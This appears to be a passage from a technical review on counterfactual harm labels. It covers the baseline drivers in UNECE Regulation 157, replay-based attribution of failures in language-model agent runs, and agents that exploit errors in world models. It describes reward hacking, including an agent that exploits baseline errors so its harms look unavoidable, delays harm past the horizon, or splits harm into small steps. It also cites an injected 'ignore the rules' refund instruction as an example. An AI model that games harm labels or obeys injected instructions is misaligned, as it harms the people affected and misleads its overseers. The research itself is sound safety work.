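Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on a motorway and can ask a person to take over. Its guidance on collisions deals with three situations:

- a car cuts in from the next lane;
- the car in front leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle;
- the car in front brakes suddenly.

In each case, a simulation replaces the system with a model driver. If the model driver avoids the collision, the situation is preventable, and the system has to avoid it too. Otherwise the situation is unpreventable, and a collision there does not show that the system falls below the standard. UNECE still expects automated systems to avoid some of these unpreventable collisions.

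If a system collides in a preventable situation, the collision fits the label's original definition because it happens in the system's run but not in the baseline. The label matters because a manufacturer must show that its system minimizes risk at least as well as a competent and careful driver could.

The regulation offers two model drivers as guidance. One reacts when certain thresholds are crossed, and the other, the fuzzy safety model, reacts in proportion to the danger. Both can brake but not steer, so a collision that only swerving could avoid counts as unpreventable.

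| When a car cuts in | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of danger | The other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | The two cars' projected paths meet |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk and 0.75 s to respond | 0.75 s |
| Condition for braking | Less than 2 s to a collision | The gap is shorter than a safe distance |
| Gentle braking | None | Up to 4 m/s² |
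| Hardest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

Suppose the model driver is driving at 60 km/h and a car driving at 40 km/h cuts in. The gap shrinks by 5.6 metres each second. With the threshold model, it shrinks by 6.4 metres during the 1.15 seconds before braking starts and by another 3.6 metres before the speeds match. The collision is preventable if the gap is at least 10 metres when the other car leaves the middle of its lane, but unpreventable if the gap is 8 metres and the other car moves across quickly.

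The fuzzy model starts braking much earlier. It computes two distances from its own speed v and the other car's speed w, both in metres per second:

d_safe = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 4) − w²/(2 × 7) + 2

d_unsafe = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 6) − w²/(2 × 7)

The 0.75 is the reaction time. The 4 and 6 are the driver's own gentle and hardest braking, and the 7 is the hardest braking assumed for the other car. In the example, d_safe is 40.4 metres and d_unsafe is 26.8. The model subtracts a 2-metre margin from the gap, then increases the braking steadily from zero at d_safe to 4 m/s² at d_unsafe. With a gap of 40 metres, the driver brakes at 0.7 m/s², about as hard as easing off the accelerator. A separate calculation for imminent collisions raises the braking to as much as 6 m/s².

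Before braking, the fuzzy model checks whether the other car could move into its path in time to be hit. If the cars are 4.5 metres long and 1.6 metres apart sideways, a sideways drift of 0.18 metres per second at a gap of 40 metres is enough to meet this condition. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026) reports that cars staying in their lane drifted at no more than 0.17 metres per second in 90 percent of the driving studied. Ordinary wandering within a lane will therefore sometimes make the fuzzy model brake.

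### Testing the model drivers on real near-crashes

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large study of everyday driving in the United States. In each one, a car cut in abruptly and the driver behind braked to avoid hitting it. The researchers reconstructed each event from video, removed the real driver's braking, and simulated how each model would respond instead. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 simulated events ended in a crash.

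| | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Timing compared with the real driver | Later in 27 of 34 | Earlier in 28 of 38 |
| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The threshold model's three crashes occurred when the other car moved sideways fast. A person would react faster in such an urgent situation, but this model always waits 1.15 seconds. The fuzzy model, by contrast, can brake too early. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the real driver, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away.

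The crash count is slightly biased against the models, because Olleja and colleagues selected only events in which the human driver had not crashed. However, only 3 of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes, so this selection probably had little effect. The difference in timing is stronger evidence, since it appears in most of the events. Two thirds of the human drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think they were closer to average drivers, or slightly worse, than to competent and careful ones, so a model of a careful driver should not brake later than they did.

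The other car followed its recorded path whatever the model driver did, as in the first stage of Waymo's procedure. A real driver who saw a car approaching fast from behind might have sped up or moved back, which might have prevented some of the three crashes. The fixed path doesn't explain why the threshold model braked late.

### When the baseline is a standard

A model driver that is too slow makes the approval test too easy. If it crashes where ordinary people do not, the test labels the crash "unpreventable", and a system can have the same crash without failing. The test becomes too strict if the model driver is too cautious, because it then labels collisions "preventable" that no competent person would have avoided.

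The two models can also give opposite labels to the same event. In the earlier example, suppose the slower car drifts a little within its lane for a second, then darts across when the gap is 8 metres. The threshold model crashes because it doesn't respond to the drift, while the fuzzy model avoids the collision because it has already begun to slow down. Olleja and colleagues describe a similar case and point out that a careful person might well not respond to the drift either.

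Waymo's simulated collisions can be factually wrong, because the real driver behind either would have braked in time or would not. Better data on human reactions would make these labels more accurate. The regulation's driver is a model rather than a particular person, so there is no such fact about what that driver would have done. The model's parameters determine exactly what the driver does, and anyone who repeats the simulation with the same model gets the same label. That label can still be wrong if the model does not fit the description "competent and careful". Olleja and colleagues tested whether it does.

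Data on real drivers are not enough for that test, because someone must also decide how much better than average a competent driver should be. Olleja and colleagues accept that a careful driver might brake substantially earlier than the people in their sample, provided the braking is a clear response to the other car cutting in. They object to the fuzzy model because it often brakes before there is anything to respond to. A regulator who wanted cars to drive very defensively could accept this early braking and choose the model.

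Like any label whose baseline is a careful driver, this one marks crashes that the automated car failed to prevent, whether or not it caused them. That suits an approval test, but counting these labels would be a poor way to estimate how many crashes automated cars cause.

### The rules adopted in 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must show this through simulation, track tests and road trials. The manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible and must equip its vehicles with a safety data recorder, which would help anyone replaying a crash later. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July still described the regulation as a draft and allowed governments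 to opt out before it took effect.

The new rules keep the competent and careful driver as the standard but do not prescribe how to test against it. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must present a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, instead of passing set procedures. Proposed guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would treat the competent and careful driver as a general point of comparison. Each manufacturer would explain how it applies the idea, with a model driver or by another method, and no method would be preferred.

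This avoids tying every manufacturer to the two models in Regulation 157, which Olleja concludes do not perform like competent and careful drivers. Olleja suggests including urgency in such models, and tests a definition under which a lane change begins when a car's sideways speed reaches 0.15 metres per second. This detects a fast cut-in sooner than a rule based only on position, but produces some false alarms. If manufacturers choose their own model drivers, however, two could label the same collision differently, and an authority comparing their figures would need to know which driver each had simulated.

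## Replaying software agents' runs to find the step that caused a failure

Replaying a language-model agent's run in test software is easier than simulating a car crash, which requires guesses about how other drivers would have reacted. A program can save the state of the software before any step, as a checkpoint, and later continue the run from it with one thing changed. The software serves as its own world model, so there are no prediction errors. The uncertainty comes from the agent, which may act differently each time it continues from the same checkpoint.

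### The decisive failure step

Most of this work looks for the decisive failure step, which Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, define as the earliest step at which a single corrected action would have reversed the failure. In the notation of *ReCast* (2026), slightly simplified, this is

t* = min{t : Z(τ with aₜ replaced by ãₜ) = 1}

where τ is the failed run, aₜ is the action at step t, ãₜ is a corrected action, and Z equals 1 if a run succeeds. Everything before step t stays the same, and the agent chooses all its later actions afresh. Each step therefore has its own counterfactual event label, with the failure as the event and the corrected run as the baseline. The decisive failure step is the earliest one with a true label.

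Many methods don't replay the run. Xia and colleagues have a language model read the log and reason about which correction would have worked. They object that replay gives unstable answers, because changing one step also changes the later prompts and tool results. But a model that reads the log gives a single answer where repeated replays would show a range, so the instability is hidden rather than removed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should test the claim by replay from a restored state. For this paper, two language models classified the same 41 papers on failure analysis. One found a single paper that restored an intermediate state and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

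### Correcting each step in turn

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented an early system that did run the replays. They collected runs from six systems in which several language-model agents work together on coding, mathematics or general research tasks. For each failed run, they gave a language model the log, the error messages and the correct answer, and it proposed a small correction to the first step. Their program made the correction and re-ran everything after it. If the run still failed, the program tried correcting the next step, stopping at the first correction that led to success.

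They also took successful runs and corrupted a randomly chosen step in each. If the run then failed, they labelled that step as decisive. The two methods produced about 2,500 labelled runs, which they used to train a small model to identify the decisive step from the log alone. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs with human annotations, the small model identified the right step in 21 percent of one set of runs and 37 percent of another. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, did so in 19 and 39 percent.

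The search replays each step only once, so a lucky success can make it stop at the wrong step. Suppose the agent has a 10 percent chance of succeeding on any new attempt, whatever the correction, and the real error is at step 11. The search makes ten attempts before it gets there, so it has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent chance of stopping too early. In the corrupted runs, undoing the corruption would restore a run known to succeed, but changing an earlier step might also have avoided the failure, so the corrupted step need not be the earliest one where a change would have worked.

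### Subtracting a placebo

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) replays the original action as well as the corrected one, to distinguish a good correction from a lucky second attempt. Its deterministic test environment simulates the back office of an online shop, where an agent reads policies, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends emails. To restore a state, the program repeats every recorded action and checks that each result matches the log exactly.

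A diagnosing model reads a failed run and chooses one step and one replacement action. The agent that failed then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action, which acts as a placebo. The score is

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The program discards or shortens free text in the replacement, so the diagnosing model can't simply tell the agent what to do.

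Canale and Soulis used 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps each. They chose runs in which the agent had little chance of recovering by itself. It had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and at least four of five replays from its first irreversible action. The scores of 13 diagnosing models ranged from 32.3 to 51.3 percentage points, with Grok 4.7 highest. No two models' scores differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for the number of comparisons, and there were 5 runs that no model repaired.

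In the placebo runs, the program picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action there, and 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded. Without this comparison, these successes would count in favor of a diagnosis even if it were worthless.

In one run, the agent was supposed to compensate a customer for late deliveries but failed because of a missing or incomplete email. The diagnosing models proposed different repairs, including these:

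| Step | Replacement | Successes after the replacement | Successes after the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Changing either step 34 or step 43 could rescue the run, so the failure has no single causal step. Canale and Soulis also describe an agent that skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund would fix the run. Their score counts both repairs as correct, whereas scoring against a single root-cause label would count one of them as wrong.

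Models also watched runs live, with one chance to replace an action before it took effect and without being told whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when diagnosing finished runs but only 30.6 when supervising the same runs live. It often intervened early by making the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later.

### Why the last step often looks decisive

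A method can sometimes score well at naming the decisive step without reading the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always names the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time. That range comes from three sets of runs they generated in τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, although Canale and Soulis cite it as a result about existing benchmarks. On Who&When, the best rule based on position alone is right in only 12 to 16 percent of runs.

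Most of the agents in those three sets failed by giving up while the task could still have been completed, either by stopping or by passing the customer to a human. No earlier step had made the task impossible, so the labelling convention marks the point where the agent gave up, which is at or near the end of the run.

Naagarajan and Streif check for a decisive step without using the random agent. In τ-bench, success depends only on the final state of a database. Their program replays the log up to a given step, applies the known correct actions, and tests whether the database can still reach its target. The decisive step is the first one after which it can't. Only 66 of 596 failures had such a step, and on those failures the last-step rule does little better than chance. The share of failures with a decisive step varies widely. For one agent it was 2 percent on retail tasks and 36 percent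 on airline tasks, and for GPT-4.1 on a set of telecom tasks it was 87 percent.

This test finds the point of no return, which may come after the earliest step whose correction would have helped. For example, if refunds are irreversible, the agent that skipped the policy at step 5 doesn't pass the point of no return until step 40.

Canale and Soulis tested the last-step rule by replaying runs. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 28.1 points when it had to change the last step, compared with 45.2 when it could choose any step. Some runs failed only because they lacked a final action, so the lower score is still well above zero.

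### Drawing the agent's action again

The result of replaying a run with a corrected action depends on how good the correction is. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) instead draws a new action from the same agent in the same state and lets the run continue many times. This measures how much the outcome depended on the action the agent happened to take at that step.

Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and sends a confirmation. Redrawing the lookup also redraws every later step, including the decision, so the lookup appears to affect the outcome even if it was harmless. Shah therefore looks for the last step where redrawing still changes the failure rate by a statistically significant amount. Shah calls this the point of commitment, and in this example it is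 the decision to pay.

Picking a single step doesn't work when a failure needs two errors. Suppose a run fails only if steps A and B both go wrong, as they did, and each has a 0.3 chance of going wrong when redrawn. Redrawing both lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.3² = 0.09, a drop of 0.91. Redrawing either one alone lowers it to 0.3, a drop of 0.7, and the two drops add up to 1.4, which is too much. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit, averages a step's contribution with the other step redrawn and with the other step kept as it was:

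½ × [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455

Each step thus gets half of the 0.91. In a synthetic model with the same total, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45.

Shah's program runs its replays, but the tests used synthetic models with known answers, and the demonstrations used mock tools. These results show that the arithmetic works, but they don't measure how often real failures have a clear point of commitment.

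The replays are also interventional from the changed step onwards, because the agent draws new random numbers. Reusing the old numbers would not fully solve this, because the agent reads different text after the change, and someone would have to decide which old number to use for each new word. This is the coupling problem again, which Shah leaves for later work.

### When a model predicts the rest of the run

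A replay can also stop without running the remaining steps. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose up to three small corrections for each step of a failed run. A step counts as responsible if any of its corrections leads to success. They report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43 percent.

They executed the corrected run only for MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, where they repaired 201 of 488 failures. (Their counts of 523 successes and 488 failures for MBPP add up to 1,011, but they list only 947 tasks.) For arithmetic, web questions and medical browsing, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would have reached the right answer. These predictions account for 354 of the 555 repairs.

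Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 predicted repairs by hand from each of the two browsing sets. They could not judge 8 of the 30 repairs for web questions, and confirmed 91 percent of the rest. For medical browsing, they confirmed 86 percent of the repairs they could judge. The prompt for corrections contained the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the success rate per correction fell by 21 percentage points for web questions and 6 for medical browsing.

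In a separate arithmetic test with five corrections per step, the model predicted that at least two corrections would work for 615 of the 825 steps in 100 failed runs. It is unlikely that three quarters of the steps contained the error. Either inserting a correct calculation almost anywhere can fix an arithmetic solution, or the model predicts success too often. Executing the corrected runs would show which explanation is right.

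### Labelling every available action

Replay can also label choices in advance, without starting from a failure. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) saved 1,036 decision points from runs in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools. At each point, their program makes one copy of the environment for each type of action allowed there: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. In each copy, it forces the agent to take that type of action for one turn, then lets the agent choose its own actions for the rest of the run.

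This produced 3,115 continuations, each labelled for success, interaction cost and critical error. A critical error occurs when the environment accepts an irreversible action without the required authorization. Any branch can serve as the baseline for another, so a designer can look up whether asking the user would have avoided a critical error that followed an irreversible change.

Liu and colleagues combine the three labels into a single score, success − λ × cost − η × critical error. They then train a small controller, SURE-Act, to predict the labels and choose the best action for an agent that stays unchanged. The controller hands control back to the agent after making the same choice three times in a row. On 89 families of unseen tasks, it raised the benchmark score by 0.02 to 0.06, depending on the agent's size, but the confidence interval included zero for two of the three sizes. When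 the controller kept control throughout, the score on the original task families fell by 0.07. One likely reason is that each label describes one forced action followed by the agent's own choices, not a series of forced actions.

Critical errors became more frequent in every evaluation for which Liu and colleagues report them. Training on a single continuation per action may have contributed. Only about 4 percent of the continuations contained a critical error, and if an action has a 4 percent risk of leading to one, a single continuation will contain no critical error 96 percent of the time.

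The training also rewards the controller for ranking two actions in the same order as their labels. Suppose one action saves 0.1 in cost nine times out of ten, but causes a critical error the tenth time and loses 2 points. It loses 0.11 on average, yet nine labels in ten rank it higher, so the ranking part of the training teaches the controller to rank it higher too. Liu and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible, but no experiment shows that they caused the extra critical errors.

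### How many replays a label needs

Liu and colleagues ran the agent at temperature zero, where a language model always picks the most likely next word. The best action still changed across three labelling runs at 345 of 725 checkpoints. Shah explains that when a model runs on a provider's servers, its output can vary even at this setting, because rounding errors depend on how the server groups requests.

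Suppose the agent succeeds 50 percent of the time after its original action and 80 percent of the time after a correction. With one replay of each, the correction looks better only 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent of the time. The two tie 50 percent of the time, and the original looks better 10 percent of the time. With five replays of each, the original still does at least as well 24 percent of the time.

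A standard formula gives the number of replays each action needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.5)² ≈ 36

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Labelling one step therefore takes about 72 replays, and exact tests for small samples need somewhat more. If the 50 percent rate is already known, about 20 replays of the correction are enough.

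Larger differences take fewer replays to detect, so it helped that Canale and Soulis selected runs with little chance of recovery. If the replacement made no difference, five successes with it and none without it would occur about once in 250 times. Three successes with it and none without it, the result for step 34 in the table, would occur about once in 12 times, so that label is doubtful.

Scores averaged over many runs are less sensitive to the number of continuations. When Canale and Soulis used one continuation instead of five, a model's score changed by only 3.2 points on average, because errors in different runs partly cancelled out.

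### What a program cannot rewind

The refunds and emails in the simulated shop are easy to undo because no bank or customer receives them. Real services and people can't be returned to an earlier state, so a replay needs substitutes for them. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope. Bonagiri and colleagues saved the results of web searches, for example, but a corrected query may need a page that nobody saved.

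In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and the choice of model can affect the results. Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with a smaller open model as the customer and kept the agent and its settings the same. The score of a text-based failure detector fell from 0.81 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A label from a replay with a simulated customer therefore has some of the same uncertainty as Waymo's simulated collisions.

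### The cost of replays

| Work | Continuations for each step tested | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | About 2,500 labelled runs |
| Bonagiri and colleagues | Up to 3, mostly predicted | 1,299 failed runs, about $85 in model fees |
| Canale and Soulis | 10 | 6,258 continuations, 39,451 agent steps |
| Liu and colleagues | 1 per legal action | 3,115 continuations from 1,036 decision points |
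| Naagarajan and Streif | None by the agent | 596 failed runs, no model calls |

Bonagiri and colleagues report fees that come to about 7 cents per failed run, including the cost of the original runs. The figure is low partly because predicting an outcome costs less than executing a long continuation.

Canale and Soulis tested only the steps that the diagnosing models chose. Most of these were late in the run, so a continuation took only about six agent steps on average. Labelling every step of a 66-step run, with an average of 33 steps still to run, would take about 22,000 agent steps at ten continuations per step (66 × 10 × 33). That is more than half of what their whole study used. At 72 continuations per step, it would take about 157,000.

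## Agents that profit from errors in the world model

A learned world model always makes some prediction errors, unlike a replay of a software agent's run in its own test environment. When the model's predictions affect an agent's reward, training can lead the agent to the errors that raise its reward most. Researchers call this model exploitation. It can make a harm label inaccurate even if the label was accurate when the designer tested it, because the agent's behaviour changes after the test.

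### The jumping box and the ten-point dance

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its soft handle and lift it off a table. The policy was trained only in a learned world model, which generated video of what the robot's camera would show. Part of the model rewarded the policy for frames that resembled demonstrations of the task. The policy learned to move the hand into the lifting pose, which made the box jump into its grasp in the generated video. In another rollout, the hand stayed at a distance and pulled the box towards it with what the researchers call an "invisible force".

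In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) had one language model play both the player and the game world in a text adventure. In a closet, the player tried "dance". The simulated game rejected the action as impossible there but added ten points to the score. The player concluded that silly actions earn points and tried "sing".

Gou and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not estimate how often it happens, but they did measure the effect of relying on simulated replies. They trained a copy of the model on the player's decisions and checked how much of the benefit of past experience it kept. In the game with the closet, the copy kept 87 percent when each simulated branch stopped after one decision, before the world model had replied. It kept 68 percent with two decisions and one simulated reply between them, and 19 percent with up to 100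 decisions. Both ordinary and exploited prediction errors contributed to these losses. In one of the other games, the version with one simulated reply did better than the version with none.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained agents in a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. Some agents exploited the model's errors by moving in ways that stopped the monsters from firing or put out fireballs in flight. With the model's randomness turned down, agents survived for 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, where random play lasted 210. At that setting, the model's monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so there was no danger to learn from. Turning the randomness up lowered survival in the model to 918 steps but raised it in the real game to 1,092.

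### Why an imperfect model can almost always be exploited

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let J(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns in the real world, and Ĵ(π) the total it earns in the world model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′)  and  Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

In the robot's case, π could be a clumsy but genuine attempt to grasp the handle, and π′ the move that makes the box jump. The definition concerns only how the model ranks policies, so a model that overestimated every policy's reward by a tenth would be inaccurate but not exploitable.

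The main theorem shows that exploitation is hard to rule out. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state, and a designer can adjust these probabilities slightly in many directions. If the real reward and the model's reward rise fastest in different directions at some policy, a small adjustment exists that raises the model's reward and lowers the real one. The model then ranks the policies before and after that adjustment wrongly. The paper proves that if the two directions agree at every policy, the model ranks all policies correctly.

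A model is therefore exploitable on any set of policies that allows such adjustments, unless it ranks every policy correctly or one of the two worlds gives all policies the same reward. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always choose the same action in a given state, doesn't prevent this. A model can be unexploitable on a finite set of policies, but the paper finds no general condition that guarantees it. The results cover worlds with finitely many states and actions.

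The theorem shows only that a wrongly ranked pair exists. The two policies may differ by a negligible amount, and training may never come across them. The paper therefore also defines a weaker property. A model is ε-exploitable if it ranks some pair wrongly and both differences in reward, the real one and the simulated one, exceed ε. If the reward for each step is between 0 and 1, this cannot happen as long as

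1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count under the discount factor γ. The right side is the safe horizon. The model's error δ is the largest gap between the real and predicted probability of any next event, over all states and actions.

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.0001 extends it to 101 steps, so planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model a hundred times as accurate. Because δ is the largest error anywhere, one badly modelled state is enough to make the safe horizon very short. If the box is certain to jump in the model but certain to stay put in reality, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is two steps, whereas the robot's training episodes lasted 64 steps.

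### When the model supplies only the baseline

An agent whose reward includes a harm label often acts in the real world, while the world model only simulates the baseline. The agent can't use an error in the model to make a box jump, because its actions have real results. But an error in the baseline makes the label wrong, which makes the reward wrong too. Pursuing this incorrect reward in the real world is called reward hacking.

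Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Here one reward function uses the correct harm label and the other uses the label computed with the model. A policy's total reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that state times how often the policy does so. If we plot policies by these frequencies, those with equal total reward lie on a flat surface. Two reward functions that rank policies differently have surfaces at different angles, and the wedge between them contains policies that one function ranks higher, and the other lower, than the policies where the surfaces cross. As with world models, a proxy is safe on a large set of policies only if it ranks them all correctly or ranks them all equally.

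This theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. A label that depends on earlier events satisfies this assumption if the state includes a record of them.

Some errors do no damage if the agent has only a few options. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms. If its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never prefers a worse set of rooms to a better one, but if the reward counts only the attic, it prefers cleaning only the attic to cleaning both of the other rooms. Similarly, a label that misses some harms can do no damage or great damage, depending on what else the agent could do.

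Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. An example shows what can turn one into the other.

### Two corridors

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a long route or by a shortcut through either of two corridors. The shortcut earns 0.5 more reward than the long route, but the robot always breaks a vase when it takes the shortcut. The vase would otherwise have stayed intact, so each trip through a corridor does real harm. A true harm label subtracts 1 from the robot's reward.

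The model predicts the baseline correctly in the first corridor. In the second corridor, it wrongly predicts 90 percent of the time that the vase would have fallen anyway, and in those cases the label is false. The shares of logged runs in the table come from an earlier version of the robot, which usually took the long route.

| Route | Share of logged runs | Label is true | Average reward | Reward with correct labels |
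|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 90% | Never | 0 | 0 |
| First corridor | 8% | Always | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second corridor | 2% | In 10% of runs | +0.4 | −0.5 |

On the logs, the label is right in every run outside the second corridor and in a tenth of the runs inside it, so its overall accuracy is 98.2 percent. An inspector who could recognize every wrong label would still have a 40 percent chance of finding none in a random sample of 50 runs. But a robot trained on this reward learns to use the second corridor every time, because no other behavior gets a reward above 0. The label's accuracy then falls to 10 percent, and a vase breaks in every run. The robot can learn this behavior by trial and error, without any information about the world model.

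*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes this kind of failure. It calls a proxy reward reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and hackable if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Here, the base policy is the earlier robot. Across its runs, the reward it received and the reward with correct labels had a correlation of 0.62. With correct labels, it earned an average reward of −0.05, while the retrained robot earned −0.5.

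Raising the penalty helps only if the label is sometimes true. A harm penalty above 5 would make the second corridor unprofitable, because a tenth of the penalty would outweigh the 0.5. If the model always predicted a fall, the label would never be true and no penalty would be large enough. The same would happen if the model gave every run in the second corridor a harm probability of 0.1 and the label used a threshold of 0.5.

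Errors in the other direction make the agent too cautious. If the model wrongly predicted that a doomed vase would have survived, the label would wrongly attribute the break to the robot, and the robot would learn to avoid that corridor. Avoiding it reduces performance somewhat but breaks no vases. Training therefore leads the agent to exploit mainly the errors that label harm it caused as unavoidable, even if the model makes both kinds equally often.

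### Harm that escapes a correct model

An agent can also avoid a label even when the world model makes no mistakes. If the horizon is 100 steps, an agent that can choose between a quick harm and a slow one will learn to prefer the slow one, such as leaving on a tap that floods the kitchen at step 150. A longer horizon would catch the flood but give the agent more prediction errors to exploit.

An agent can also avoid the label by splitting harm into small steps. Suppose the forbidden event is "the action spilled more than a litre", and the agent spills 0.3 litres in each of ten steps. Every step is labelled false, although three litres end up on the floor. Adding up the harm over the run fixes this.

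A designer needs to know which of these failures has occurred, because a better model would fix neither the flood nor the spills. If the label changes when the simulation runs for longer, the horizon was too short. If it changes when the designer adds up the harm from each step, the harm was split across steps. If neither changes the label, the designer should check the simulated baseline against reality. Even a perfect model wouldn't fix a badly chosen default, such as doing nothing on a winding road.

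### Retraining the model where the agent goes

The most direct defence is to collect data on the states that the agent exploits. Amigo and colleagues ran each policy that exploited the world model on the real robot, recorded what happened, and retrained the model. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of recordings to the original 16.5. In each round they started from the model trained on the original recordings and trained it on all the data collected so far. People also looked for errors by controlling the simulated robot through a virtual-reality headset.

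In the retrained model, the box no longer jumped, and the final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. That comparison included no policy trained in the same model without the repairs, so the result doesn't show how much the repairs contributed.

Other projects differ in how often they update the model. Luo and colleagues correct theirs continually with real attempts by the policy being trained, because an improving policy moves into the states least covered by the model's training data. *WoVR* (2026) updates its model only occasionally, which avoids constant human supervision and resetting. With less frequent updates, an agent can train on the same error for longer.

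An exploiting policy must be safe enough to run. A robot hand that closes on empty air does no damage, but every run through the second corridor breaks a vase. These runs also provide the wrong data for a label, because they show what happens when the robot takes the shortcut, while the error is in the prediction for a robot that stays still.

To correct the baseline, the designer has to run the default policy from the states the agent now visits. That is easy here, because the designer can leave the robot standing in the second corridor and watch the vase. If the model were right, the chance of three vases in a row surviving would be 1 in 1,000. Running the default is much harder when it means withholding a treatment. Even unlimited data of this kind gives only the default's average outcome, which may not show what would have happened in a particular run.

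When new data are unavailable, people may be able to correct the model by judgment alone. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) train a world model to assign a higher probability to whichever of two imagined transitions is judged more realistic. Judging which transition does the task better could reward errors in the model, since an agent that walks through a wall reaches the goal sooner.

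It took about a million randomly chosen comparisons to match 1,000 real transitions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore chose comparisons from states where several copies of the model disagreed. In 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 of these comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6 to 97.2 percent, compared with 93.2 percent for comparisons from randomly chosen states. In a box-pushing puzzle, the targeted comparisons improved the model, while random ones made it worse.

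A program that knew the true transitions made all these comparisons, so the experiments do not show how well people would do. They also measured prediction errors and did not test whether an agent could still exploit the model. Errors in a baseline can be harder to spot because they can look realistic. A person would notice a box jumping across a table, but would have no reason to object to a baseline that wrongly shows a vase falling off a shelf.

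### Labelling by the worst case

Many methods assume a bad outcome wherever the world model is uncertain. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe two of them, MOPO and MOReL. MOPO lowers the reward where several models disagree, and MOReL ends a rollout once the disagreement passes a limit. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate model to score how much each part of a rollout looks like a hallucination, and penalizes the agent for the parts that look most like one.

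These methods protect an agent that trains inside the model, but they would backfire if applied unchanged to a baseline. Lowering the predicted value of an uncertain baseline makes it look as if things would have gone badly without the agent, so the label understates the harm the agent caused. For a harm label, the cautious assumption is that things would have gone well without the agent.

One way to apply it is to compute the label with several models and keep the highest value. Suppose three models estimate the chance that the vase in the second corridor would have fallen anyway at 90, 60 and 5 percent. The labels are then 0.1, 0.4 and 0.95. Using the highest label, the shortcut gives a reward of 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45, so the robot goes back to the long route.

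This works only if at least one model avoids the error. Models trained on the same logs may all make the same mistake in the second corridor, because the logs contain few runs there. If all three predict a fall 90 percent of the time, they agree perfectly and the highest label is still 0.1. The spread of a single model's predictions can be just as misleading. Amigo and colleagues divided the spread of each model's predictions by the model's actual error. The ratio was 0.67 for their main world model and 0.28 for a smaller one, which they call "confidently wrong". Policies trained with only the smaller model failed in all ten attempts on the real robot.

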